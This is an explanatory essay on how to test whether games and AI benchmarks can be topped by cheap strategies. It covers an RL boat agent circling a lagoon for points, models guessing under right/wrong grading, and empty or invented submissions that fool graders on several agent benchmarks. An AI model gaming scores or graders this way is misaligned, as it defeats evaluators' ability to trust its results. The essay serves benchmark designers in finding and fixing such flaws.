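# Cheap winning strategies in games and AI benchmarks: how to test whether a scoring system has one

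## What a cheap winning strategy is

A scoring system has a cheap winning strategy when an entrant, whether a human player, an AI model or a ten-line script, can score at or near the top with little of the ability the designer wants the score to measure. Game designers look for such strategies because one can leave players with nothing interesting to decide. People who build benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, worry about them because if a script that cannot do the task can top the ranking, a high rank is poor evidence that any other entrant can do it.

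OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that points would track the informal aim, so they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course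 normally.

The agent broke no rule of the game. DeepMind (2020) later explained the result as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving a learner small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best, and in CoastRunners they made circling the best strategy.

Cases like this are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The law gives a designer reason to expect trouble but doesn't show where to look. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives formal conditions under which an agent can game a proxy, but someone with a particular test still has to find the strategy that games it. Game theory has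 a more useful vocabulary for finding that strategy.

### Strategies, payoffs and dominance

A strategy is a plan that covers every decision a player might face. A payoff is the number a player receives once all the players have chosen their strategies. In an invented two-player fighting game, the first player can repeat one low kick, vary the moves, or block and wait, while the opponent can attack or defend. The entries are the first player's points.

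| First player's strategy | Opponent attacks | Opponent defends |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the kick | 9 | 6 |
| Vary the moves | 7 | 6 |
| Block and wait | 4 | 3 |

The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) distinguishes three grades of dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the other players do. Repeating the kick strictly dominates blocking because it earns 9 rather than 4 against an attacker and 6 rather than 3 against a defender. A strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and does better in at least one case. Repeating the kick weakly dominates varied play because it earns 9 rather than 7 against an attacker and the same against a defender. Very weak dominance requires only that a strategy never do worse.

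Under the loosest definition, a dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. This definition suits someone checking a test, because even an exploit that only ties with skilled play makes it impossible to tell the two apart by score.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against one given way of playing, and there may be several. In the table, the kick is the only best response to an attacker, while kicking and varying the moves are equally good against a defender. Suppose the designer changes the game so that varied play earns 8 against a defender. The kick is still the best response to an attacker, but it is no longer dominant, because a player who always kicks earns less against a defender than one who varies the moves.

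Dominant strategies are rare in naturally occurring games, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown note, and matter most in games that experts build by hand, such as benchmarks. A dominant strategy is not a defect in itself, because a benchmark's designer would be happy if the dominant strategy were to do the task well.

### What game designers mean by "degenerate"

Game designers call the bad kind of cheap winning strategy a degenerate strategy. *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman's textbook *Rules of Play* (2003), defines it as a way of playing that exploits a weakness in the design and so guarantees success. In one of its examples, a player can beat a hypothetical fighting game by repeating a single technique and ignoring the system of moves that the designers carefully built. The player isn't cheating, because they obey every written rule, but they violate the spirit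 of the game.

"Guarantees" is too strong for some of the chapter's own examples. The makers of the strategy game Command and Conquer intended it to reward steady planning, but some players learned to build a group of tanks immediately and destroy the enemy base before its owner could prepare. This "tank rush" ruined many matches, but it also led to new defences, and the game ended up with more ways to play than before.

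Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?*, an essay on tabletop design, defines a game as degenerate when play stays within the rules but collapses into something simpler and different in kind. This definition doesn't require a guaranteed win. The essay's borderline case is Big Money, a simple strategy for the card game Dominion in which the player buys a Province with 8 coins, Gold with 6 or 7, and Silver with 5 or fewer. It almost always beats novices, but adding one card, the Smithy, makes a stronger version, so plain Big Money is not dominant.

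Degenerate play and a dominant strategy can each occur without the other. In a three-player war game, everyone may sit behind their defences and wait for the others to weaken each other. Play then stalls, which is degenerate, though waiting may not win the game for anybody. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting strictly dominates, but the essay does not count the game as degenerate, presumably because a game with a single two-way choice has no richer play to lose.

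Anyone with a payoff table can check dominance cell by cell, but degeneracy takes judgement about how much of the intended game is left, and people disagree. *Breaking the Rules* recounts that when players discovered they could beat Pac-Man by memorising patterns of movement, some saw a violation of the game's spirit, while the pattern players thought they had found a better and more demanding way to play. A test designer needs a definition that is checkable, like dominance, and that also refers to what the designer was trying to measure.

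### A working definition for tests

A strategy is a cheap winning strategy for a given test if it meets three conditions:

1. Its score is at least that of a competent reference entrant.
2. Its cost is below a stated limit.
3. Its target ability, meaning the ability that the designer set out to measure, is below a stated level.

Suppose *S* is the scoring rule, *C* is cost and *A* is target ability measured independently of the test. A strategy *x* qualifies, against a reference entrant *r*, when *S*(*x*) ≥ *S*(*r*), *C*(*x*) < *c* and *A*(*x*) < *a*. The designer should fix *r*, *c* and *a* before looking for exploits, because it is too tempting to change them afterwards.

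The first condition is there because every test admits worthless strategies, and most of them do no harm. Tossing a coin gets about half of the questions right on a yes-or-no test, but nobody takes that score as a sign of knowledge. A worthless strategy does harm when it reaches a score that readers take for competence. A reference entrant's score is a better yardstick for competence than the maximum score, which may be out of reach for everyone. In CoastRunners, the human players were the reference entrants.

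Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, accept a headline metric only if an agent that does nothing scores below a reference agent by some positive margin. Their agent translated code from one database system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL, and an empty translation outscored it on every headline metric they had published up to then. One of these metrics compared the outputs of the two databases and gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity of 1.0. Oracle printed nothing on 11 of the first 20 units of code, so an empty translation got a perfect score on those units.

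The word "competent" also matters here. On 20 selected units, the same agent produced no substantial exact match until the fifth round of fixes to its prompt. The metrics were plainly bad, since they scored a useless empty translation above the agent's work, but the agent's weakness may also have contributed to the loss. To attribute such a loss to the metrics alone, a designer needs a reference agent shown to be competent by other evidence.

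A winning strategy counts as cheap only if using it takes few resources, because almost any test can be beaten with enough effort. A table listing the right move in every position would win a small board game without any skill at play. But if the table takes a year of computing to build, few entrants will bother, and everyone else's scores still carry information. The limit can be on money, computing time, lines of code or number of attempts, whichever is scarce for the entrants. It should apply to using the strategy rather than discovering it, since only the first user has to discover it. For example, finding the lagoon took a training run, but a player who has read about it can simply steer there.

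Without the third condition, the definition would include entrants that are efficient and good at the task. A pocket calculator is efficient and gets full marks on an arithmetic test, but it can do arithmetic. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite case, in language models compressed so that their weights take only three values. On three standard tests (CoLA, on whether sentences are grammatical; MRPC, on whether two sentences mean the same; and BoolQ, on yes-or-no questions), raw accuracy looked strong even though the model gave the same label every time. A constant answer scores well when one label is much more common than the other. The study detected the problem with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over the labels, so a constant answer to a two-label test gets exactly 50 percent.

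Evidence of low ability has to come from outside the suspect score, or the argument is circular. The easiest way to get it is to use a strategy that lacks the ability by design, such as a script that never reads the question and so cannot understand it. Where that is impossible, the evidence has to come from a second test of the same ability. The condition is ability "below a stated level" rather than "none" because real exploits often need a little skill, as when the boat in the lagoon had to steer and time its movements.

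In psychology, a test has construct validity if it "measures the phenomenon it intends to measure" (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says more precisely that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. Proving that success requires a capability is hard, but a single cheap winning strategy is enough to disprove it, because it is a way to succeed without that capability.

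### A test as a fixed opponent

Most benchmarks have one player at a time, but game theory still applies to them through the idea of a best response. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that if all the other players commit to their strategies, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem of choosing whatever earns the most against them. Before the entrant chooses a strategy, the benchmark designer makes this kind of commitment by publishing the tasks, the scoring rule and the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a success).

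The payoff table for a fixed test therefore has a single column. This is true even if the test draws its tasks at random, because the draws are not an opponent's choices, and each entry is simply an average over them. With only one column, the highest scorer is dominant. Every finite field of entrants has a highest scorer, so finding a dominant strategy is not a reason for concern without knowing what resources it required and what it can do.

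There are more columns when the tasks can change in response to the entrants. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) analysed evaluation both as agents against agents and as agents against tasks. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) used a table of scores on Atari video games as the payoff matrix of a zero-sum game, in which each side gains what the other loses. One side chose a mixture of agents, and the other chose the mixture of tasks on which those agents would score worst. A trick that is the best response to one fixed set of tasks may do badly against an opponent who picks the tasks this way, which is why a designer who finds an exploit can often counter it by changing the tasks.

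### Problems that look similar

Leaked answers raise a score only on the questions whose solutions the entrant has already seen, whereas a cheap winning strategy works just as well on new questions of the same kind.

Overfitting is tuning an entrant to the chance features of one set of test items. The advantage this gives also shrinks on new items, and overfitting can inflate the score of an entrant that has plenty of real ability.

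Measurement noise makes the same entrant score differently from run to run. Grynets and colleagues saw conversion accuracy differ by 0.056 between two identical runs over 20 cases. Noise can reorder entrants of similar strength, but it does not make an empty answer rank first every time.

Real tests can have several of these problems at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a re-analysis of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, in which correcting for both leaked solutions and weak checks cut one agent's success rate from about 12.5 percent to about 4 percent. Of the two, only weak checks are the kind of flaw that a cheap winning strategy exploits.

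### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start by working out what the scoring rule rewards, before running anything. The next step is to try trivial entrants, which do nothing or always give the same answer and take minutes to write. Another check is to withhold information that the task should require, such as the question, the picture or the current state of the game, and see how far the score drops. A computer search over simple strategies takes more work, but it can find something like the lagoon, which nobody at OpenAI had thought to look for. The leaderboard needs its own check, because combining scores into ranks can create ways to win that don't show up in any single task. The last step is to check the grader and the software around it, where an entrant may be able to get credit for a success without attempting the task.

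## Working out on paper what the scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is a formula, so a designer can work out on paper how simple strategies would score before anyone writes code. The designer can start with an entrant that has no information about the task. It can still give the same answer every time, answer at random, leave everything blank, refuse, or claim to be certain. For each of these strategies, the designer calculates the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and compares it with what a competent reference entrant would get. Such an entrant lacks the target ability by construction and takes almost no effort to run, so it already meets two of the three conditions for a cheap winning strategy.

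If the total is an average over the questions, the designer can leave random mixtures of answers off the list of options to check. An entrant that says "yes" to a random third of the questions and "no" to the rest has an expected score between that of always saying "yes" and that of always saying "no", so one of the two constant answers does at least as well as the mixture. Some scores depend on the whole set of answers at once, and for those the designer has to work out the mixtures too.

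The designer should also look for conflicts between the score and the aim of the test by taking an entrant of any strength, changing its behaviour in a way that anyone would call worse, and checking whether its score goes up.

### Guessing when unsure

Right/wrong grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If an entrant's best answer has probability *p* of being correct, guessing scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better choice however small *p* is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state this as a general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*: whatever an entrant believes about the right answer, abstaining is never optimal under such a grader. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't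 know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Blind guessing rarely earns a top score by itself, since it averages only 25 percent on a test with four options per question. The bigger problem is that it distorts comparisons between entrants that can answer some of the questions. Suppose two models can each work out the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. If one leaves the other 40 blank and the second guesses on them, the first scores 60 and the second scores 70 on average, despite having the same ability.

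The usual repair is a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each error, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score of answering is then

*p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) = (*p*−*t*)/(1−*t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and an entrant that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

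On a four-option test, a designer who only needs blind guessing to score zero on average can set *t* to 0.25, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer a third of a point. An entrant that can rule out one option still gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing among the other three. That seems fair, because ruling out an option takes some knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold, as several national exams have done. If entrants don't know the penalty, cautious ones will lose out when it is light and bold ones when it is heavy, so the ranking will partly reflect who guessed the penalty correctly. If they know the threshold, the best policy is always to answer when their confidence is above it and abstain otherwise.

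### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this kind. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Each model is told to answer only if it is confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer earns 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. With a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent.

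The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If *a* is the share of correct answers and *h* is the hallucination rate, the net score is 100 × (*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)).

It takes one line to work out that an entrant that never answers scores 0 under this rule. Jackson and colleagues reported that such an entrant would have come 4th among the 36 models they tested. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39 percent, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent, giving it a net score of about −10.

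Despite its lower score, GPT-5 could still be more useful than a program that never answers. Someone who can easily check answers would much rather have the 39 percent it got right. Whether the program should outscore GPT-5 depends on whether the penalty for wrong answers reflects how much they harm the people who will rely on them. Jackson and colleagues point out that blanket abstention was rare in practice. The model that abstained most still attempted 42 percent of the questions, and the next attempted 65 percent.

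The scoring formula hasn't changed, but the top scores are now higher. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67 on the revised question set of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so a model that declines every question no longer ranks near the top.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on right/wrong tests. That incentive certainly exists, but the spread between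 4 and 59 percent suggests that it doesn't by itself determine how often a model guesses.

The choice of rule greatly affects how models compare. On the older question set, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was 13 points behind GPT-6 Astra in accuracy (50 percent against 63) but only one point behind on net score (42 against 43). The rule also affects how much models appear to improve over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Right/wrong grading would have shown only the 4-point gain in accuracy, while the net score, by the formula above, rose by more than 20 points.

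### Rare events

Many tests ask an entrant to detect something uncommon, such as a fraudulent payment or a tumour in a scan. Suppose 3 percent of the cases are positive, a share called the prevalence and written π below. An entrant that always answers "no" without examining the case has an accuracy of 97 percent. A detector that correctly classifies 90 percent of the positives and 90 percent of the negatives has an accuracy of 90 percent, so it scores lower.

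Balanced accuracy removes this advantage because any constant answer scores 50 percent. Answering at random does no better on average. An entrant that says "yes" with probability *q* can expect to get a share *q* of the positives right and 1−*q* of the negatives, and the average of the two is one half whatever *q* is.

Another common choice is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of positives that the entrant finds):

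F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The strategy to check here is always saying "yes". Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence π, so F1 = 2π/(1+π). Saying "yes" at random to a share *q* of the cases gives an F1 of roughly 2π*q*/(π+*q*). This grows with *q*, so no random mix of "yes" and "no" beats always saying "yes". With 3 percent prevalence, the strategies compare as follows.

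| Strategy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 97% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 3% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 5.7% |
| Detector, 90% right on each class | 90% | 90% | 35% |

F1 looks safe in this table only because positives are rare. Always answering "yes" gets an F1 of 67 percent if half the cases are positive, and 95 percent if 90 percent are. The score also depends on which class the designer calls positive. If honest payments are the positive class in the fraud test, always answering "honest" gets an F1 of 98.5 percent on the same data.

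Balanced accuracy can make a detector look better than its users will find it. The detector in the table scores 90 percent, yet only about 22 percent of its alarms are real. Negatives outnumber positives so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. A designer who cares about false alarms should also report precision.

### Probability forecasts

In some tests, entrants give a probability instead of a yes or no. A natural way to score a forecast is to award the probability the entrant gave to the outcome that occurred. An entrant that reports *r* for an event scores *r* if the event happens and 1−*r* if it doesn't. This score is 1 minus the absolute error, so anyone who ranks forecasters by mean absolute error is using this rule.

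Suppose the entrant really believes that the event has a 70 percent chance. If it reports 0.7, it expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 1, it expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. Overstating pays, and the algebra shows that it always does. With belief *b*, the expected score is

*br* + (1−*b*)(1−*r*) = (1−*b*) + (2*b*−1)*r*.

This is a straight line in *r*. It slopes upwards when *b* is above one half, so the best report is 1, and downwards when *b* is below one half, so the best report is 0. When *b* is exactly one half, every report does equally well. The test therefore rewards entrants that report only 1 or 0, although it is supposed to reward well-judged probabilities.

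The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, squares the error instead. An entrant that reports *r* loses (1−*r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, and lower is better. Its expected loss is

*b*(1−*r*)² + (1−*b*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*br* + *b* = (*r*−*b*)² + *b*(1−*b*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *r* equals *b*, so the entrant does best by reporting what it believes. If its belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which equals the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is another.

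Under a proper scoring rule, entrants expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they believe, but an honest entrant may still know very little. For an event with 3 percent prevalence, forecasting 3 percent every time gives an average Brier loss of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. Reporting each entrant's improvement over the constant 3 percent forecast, calculated as 1 − (loss / 0.029), corrects for this. The constant 3 percent forecast then scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

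### Measures that count only one kind of failure

If a test counts only bad answers, an entrant can win by giving no real answers. One example is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer with a popular misconception. In its main task, a model writes its own answer instead of picking one from a list. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call an answer truthful if it asserts nothing false, and they accept that a model answering "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. That model would score 100 percent, compared with 94 for the human participant and 58 for the best model in the original study.

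TruthfulQA addresses this problem with a second measure, informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. When an answer must be both true and informative, the "No comment" entrant falls from 100 percent to 0. The human score fell only slightly, to 87 percent, but the best model's fell to 21 percent because well over half of its true answers were uninformative. The second measure also changes the comparison between models. The largest models were generally the least truthful but were more informative, and the UnifiedQA models, which were more truthful than the three GPT families, were the least informative of all.

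AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is one-sided in the same way when read alone, because an entrant that answers nothing gets a perfect 0 percent. In September 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and the December list has another small model, LFM3-1.7B, in third place. An entrant can also get a worse rate by playing well. With a penalty of 1, for example, an entrant that is 60 percent sure of every answer should answer everything, for an expected net score of 20. But all the questions it misses are then wrong answers rather than abstentions, so its hallucination rate is 100 percent.

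Safety tests often have this problem with refusals. Suppose a test consists of 100 requests for dangerous help, and the score is the share that an entrant doesn't fulfil. A script that refuses everything gets 100 percent. The natural second measure is the share of harmless requests that the entrant helps with, and the script gets 0 percent on it.

TruthfulQA can require the same answer to be both truthful and informative, but here declining and helping are tested on different requests, so the designer has to choose how to combine two scores. Suppose a reference model declines 90 percent of the dangerous requests and helps with 95 percent of the harmless ones. A plain average, which is balanced accuracy, gives the model 92.5 and the script that declines everything 50. A weighted average is riskier, because the script wins again if the dangerous requests carry more than about 90 percent of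 the weight. Ranking by the worse of the two scores avoids this, because the script then gets 0 and the model gets 90.

### Rules that reward doing worse

Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. The version announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15 percent of the weight, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for "non-hallucination". If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, a model that never answers gets all 5 of those points. That is far too few to win the index, where the leader then had 58, but changing the answers one at a time reveals a stranger property of the formula.

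Claude Fable 5.2's published scores imply roughly 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions per 100 questions. With that mix, the hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't get right, or 57 percent, and the two parts of the score add up to 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If the model correctly answered one of the questions it had skipped, accuracy would rise to 80 percent, but the hallucination rate would become 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, and the total would fall to 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00. The extra correct answer lowers the score because it removes an abstention from the rate's denominator. This model could gain at most about 0.06 of a point by withholding right answers, so it is hard to imagine anyone exploiting the effect. Dividing the wrong answers by all the questions would eliminate it.

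A rule with the same defect decided a football qualifying match between Barbados and Grenada in January 1994. Barbados had to win by two goals to reach the Caribbean Cup finals, and any other result would send Grenada through. Under the organisers' rules, a match level after 90 minutes went to extra time, where the first goal ended the match and counted double. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. With the score at 2–1 and a few minutes left, the possibilities were as follows.

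| Score after 90 minutes (Barbados first) | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 3–1 | Barbados go through |
| 2–1 | Grenada go through |
| 2–2 | Extra time, in which a Barbados goal makes it 4–2 and sends them through |
| 3–2 or 2–3 | Grenada go through |

Conceding a goal moves Barbados from the second row to the third, from certain elimination to a fair chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Barbados had a 10 percent chance of scoring again in normal time, and that after an own goal they had an 80 percent chance of holding on at 2–2 and then a 50 percent chance of scoring first in extra time. The own goal would raise their chance of advancing from 10 percent to 40.

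In the 87th minute a Barbados defender, Terry Sealey, deliberately scored an own goal. The Grenada players realised that a goal at either end would now send them through, because a one-goal defeat was enough, so Barbados spent the last minutes of normal time defending both goals. Barbados held out and scored in extra time. FIFA cleared Barbados of wrongdoing, and the organisers dropped the rule after the tournament.

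Barbados still needed the skill to defend and score, but the rules rewarded it for an own goal, which works against the aim of football. A designer who had written out the table for a team that needs a two-goal win would have seen this. Counting the extra-time goal once would have prevented it, because drawing level could then never have led to a two-goal win.

### Where the pencil fails

All these calculations assume that the test matches its description. The figure of 25 percent for blind guessing on a four-option test assumes that always choosing the same option is right a quarter of the time. If the question writers put the correct answer third 40 percent of the time, always choosing the third option scores 40 percent, and you can't work that out from the scoring rule. You have to look at the data to find this pattern, or subtler ones such as correct answers that tend to be longer than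 wrong ones.

The calculations also assume that the grader applies the rule correctly. Several of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed use a language model to grade answers, and they warn that it may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer. Even a modest rate of such mistakes can change the best strategy. With a threshold of 0.75, an entrant that is 70 percent sure should abstain. But if the grader accepts one wrong answer in five, the entrant's chance of getting credit is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, so it should answer. A software fault can distort scores much more, for example by giving full marks to an empty file, and reading the scoring formula won't reveal it.

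Finally, a designer can only work out the scores of strategies they think of, and they are more likely to think of always saying "no" than of circling in a lagoon to hit the same three targets.

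## Entering strategies that do nothing

Some faults only show up when an entrant goes through the finished test, with its real data, grader and software. The quickest way to look for them is to enter scripts that cannot do the task. These trivial entrants have none of the target ability, so any points they earn must come from something else. The test's floor score is the highest score any of them has reached. A model that scores below the floor may still have plenty of ability, but its score is not evidence of that ability.

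### Seven trivial entrants

The seven entrants below cover most kinds of test. None of them uses a language model, so the main expense is running the grader. This costs almost nothing unless the grader is a model rather than a program, in which case each answer takes one model call. The times are rough estimates.

| Trivial entrant | Fault it can expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | Credit for inaction, or missing output that counts as a pass | Minutes to write, one run |
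| One constant answer | Many questions with the same answer, or a model judge that a fixed text can sway | Minutes to write, one run per text |
| Uniform random choice | A pass mark within reach of luck | Minutes to write, ten or more runs |
| Most common answer | An unbalanced answer key | A count of the answer key, no run |
| Longest option | Right answers that are wordier than wrong ones | A short script, no run |
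| Every possible answer at once | A grader that accepts any reply containing the right answer | Minutes to write, one run |
| Well-formed but invented submission | A grader that checks the format and not the content | An hour or two to learn the format, one run |

A small test can make the most common answer look better than it is. If a designer places the right answers to 100 four-option questions at random, the most common position will hold about 30 by chance, so a floor of 30 percent is nothing to worry about. With 1,000 questions the floor should be about 27 percent, and 30 percent would suggest that the question writers favoured one position.

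The random entrant needs several runs because a single one may be lucky. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, used a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script did ten sessions of each of the ten tasks, and the same code scored the script and the agents. In the first round, the script too easily passed several of the benchmark's "signatures", or checks for a particular pattern of behaviour. The developers tightened two signatures, dropped one and replaced another. After these changes, the script passed no signature in half or more of its sessions.

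### Tasks that reward inaction

τ-bench tests AI agents as customer service staff for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records in a database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in and, for some tasks, checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned nothing on the airline tasks in τ-bench. It passed 38 percent of them, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. τ-bench deliberately includes requests that the agent should turn down, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that the rules forbid a refund, and refuses. The grader passes both this agent and the one that returns nothing,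 because both leave the database unchanged.

Such a test should include impossible requests, because an agent that refunds everyone who asks would be useless to an airline. The flaw is that the test checks only the database, which doesn't record whether the agent looked anything up or told the customer why it was refusing.

The same silent agent passed only 6 percent of the shop's tasks. A second trivial agent, which output all the data it could reach, did slightly better on both sets, passing 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the shop's. It gained the extra passes on tasks where the required text came straight from the database and the grader accepted it anywhere in the reply.

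WebArena, a test of using websites, has both weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues found that its model judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A". *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fixed reply that lists the whole numbers up to 999 along with "yes", "no" and a few other words. The answer to many WebArena tasks is a small number, "yes" or "no", so a grader that searches the reply for that answer will find it.

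A strategy that does nothing can even score 100 percent. FieldWorkArena has 890 tasks for agents, such as spotting safety hazards in images from factories and shops. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an empty message passed all of them. The blog post *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the benchmark's validation did not check whether answers were correct. Submitting an empty message before the release would have revealed this in minutes.

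### Is 38 percent really better than 35?

τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, so the silent agent passed 19. The GPT-4o figure works out at 17.5 tasks, which suggests that it is an average over several runs.

The silent agent does the same thing every time, so it will always pass the same 19 of these 50 tasks, and its score on them has no random error. A confidence interval makes sense only if the 50 tasks represent a larger pool of similar ones. In that case, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95 percent interval of 26 to 52 percent for the silent agent and 23 to 49 percent for GPT-4o, treating GPT-4o's score as a single run.

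Both agents faced the same tasks, so we can compare them better by counting the tasks that one passed and the other failed than by checking whether their intervals overlap, which doesn't settle whether they differ. Suppose GPT-4o passed 18 tasks in one run, consisting of 10 of the 19 that the silent agent passed and 8 of the other 31 (the split is invented). The silent agent then did better on 9 tasks and worse on 8, which could easily be chance, like 9 heads and 8 tails from a fair coin. If the agents disagreed this often on a larger test, the test would need about 1,450 tasks for a gap of 3 points to exceed the 95 percent margin of error.

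So Zhu and colleagues' statement that the trivial agent "outperforms" the GPT-4o agent is true of these 50 tasks but may not hold for similar ones. It is much more certain that the trivial agent scores too high. An agent that does nothing should score about 0, but even the lower end of its interval is 26 percent. It passes those tasks because of how the test works, so it will still pass them however much the models improve.

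τ-bench also reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of *k* attempts. This measure is meant to reward reliability, but it also improves the silent agent's standing relative to less consistent agents. The silent agent scores 38 percent for every *k*, while an agent that passes a task only some of the time scores lower as *k* grows.

### Invented submissions

A grader that rejects an empty reply can still accept nonsense in the right format. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, for this. ComtradeBench agents collect trade records from a mock online service, which sometimes returns errors or duplicates, and then submit a cleaned set with a log of what they did. The researchers ran three prepared submissions through the grader and calculated each one's F1 against the true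 records.

| Submission | Rows | Grader's score | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.648 | 0 |
| Invented | 2,345 | 0.987 | 0 |
| Correct | 2,345 | 0.987 | 1 |

The grader never compared the records with the true ones. For "correctness", it checked the number of rows against the number the entrant had declared, and for "robustness", it gave credit for a log entry recording a retry. An entrant could therefore score well by describing its work consistently, regardless of the work's quality. On a smaller task with 25 rows, correct records with a contradictory description scored about 0.58, while an empty submission with a consistent description scored 0.645.

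The leaderboard had already suggested a problem, because a script with no language model averaged 96.8, close to the 97.5 that two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged. The grader was only part of the cause. The harness, the software that runs the entrant, was retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the results itself, so the models had little left to do. When Zhang and colleagues scored seven models against the true records but left the harness unchanged, all seven still tied with a perfect score. The models' scores separated fully only when the models had to do this work themselves and the grader checked the records. Replacing the grader is therefore not always enough to lower a trivial entrant's score.

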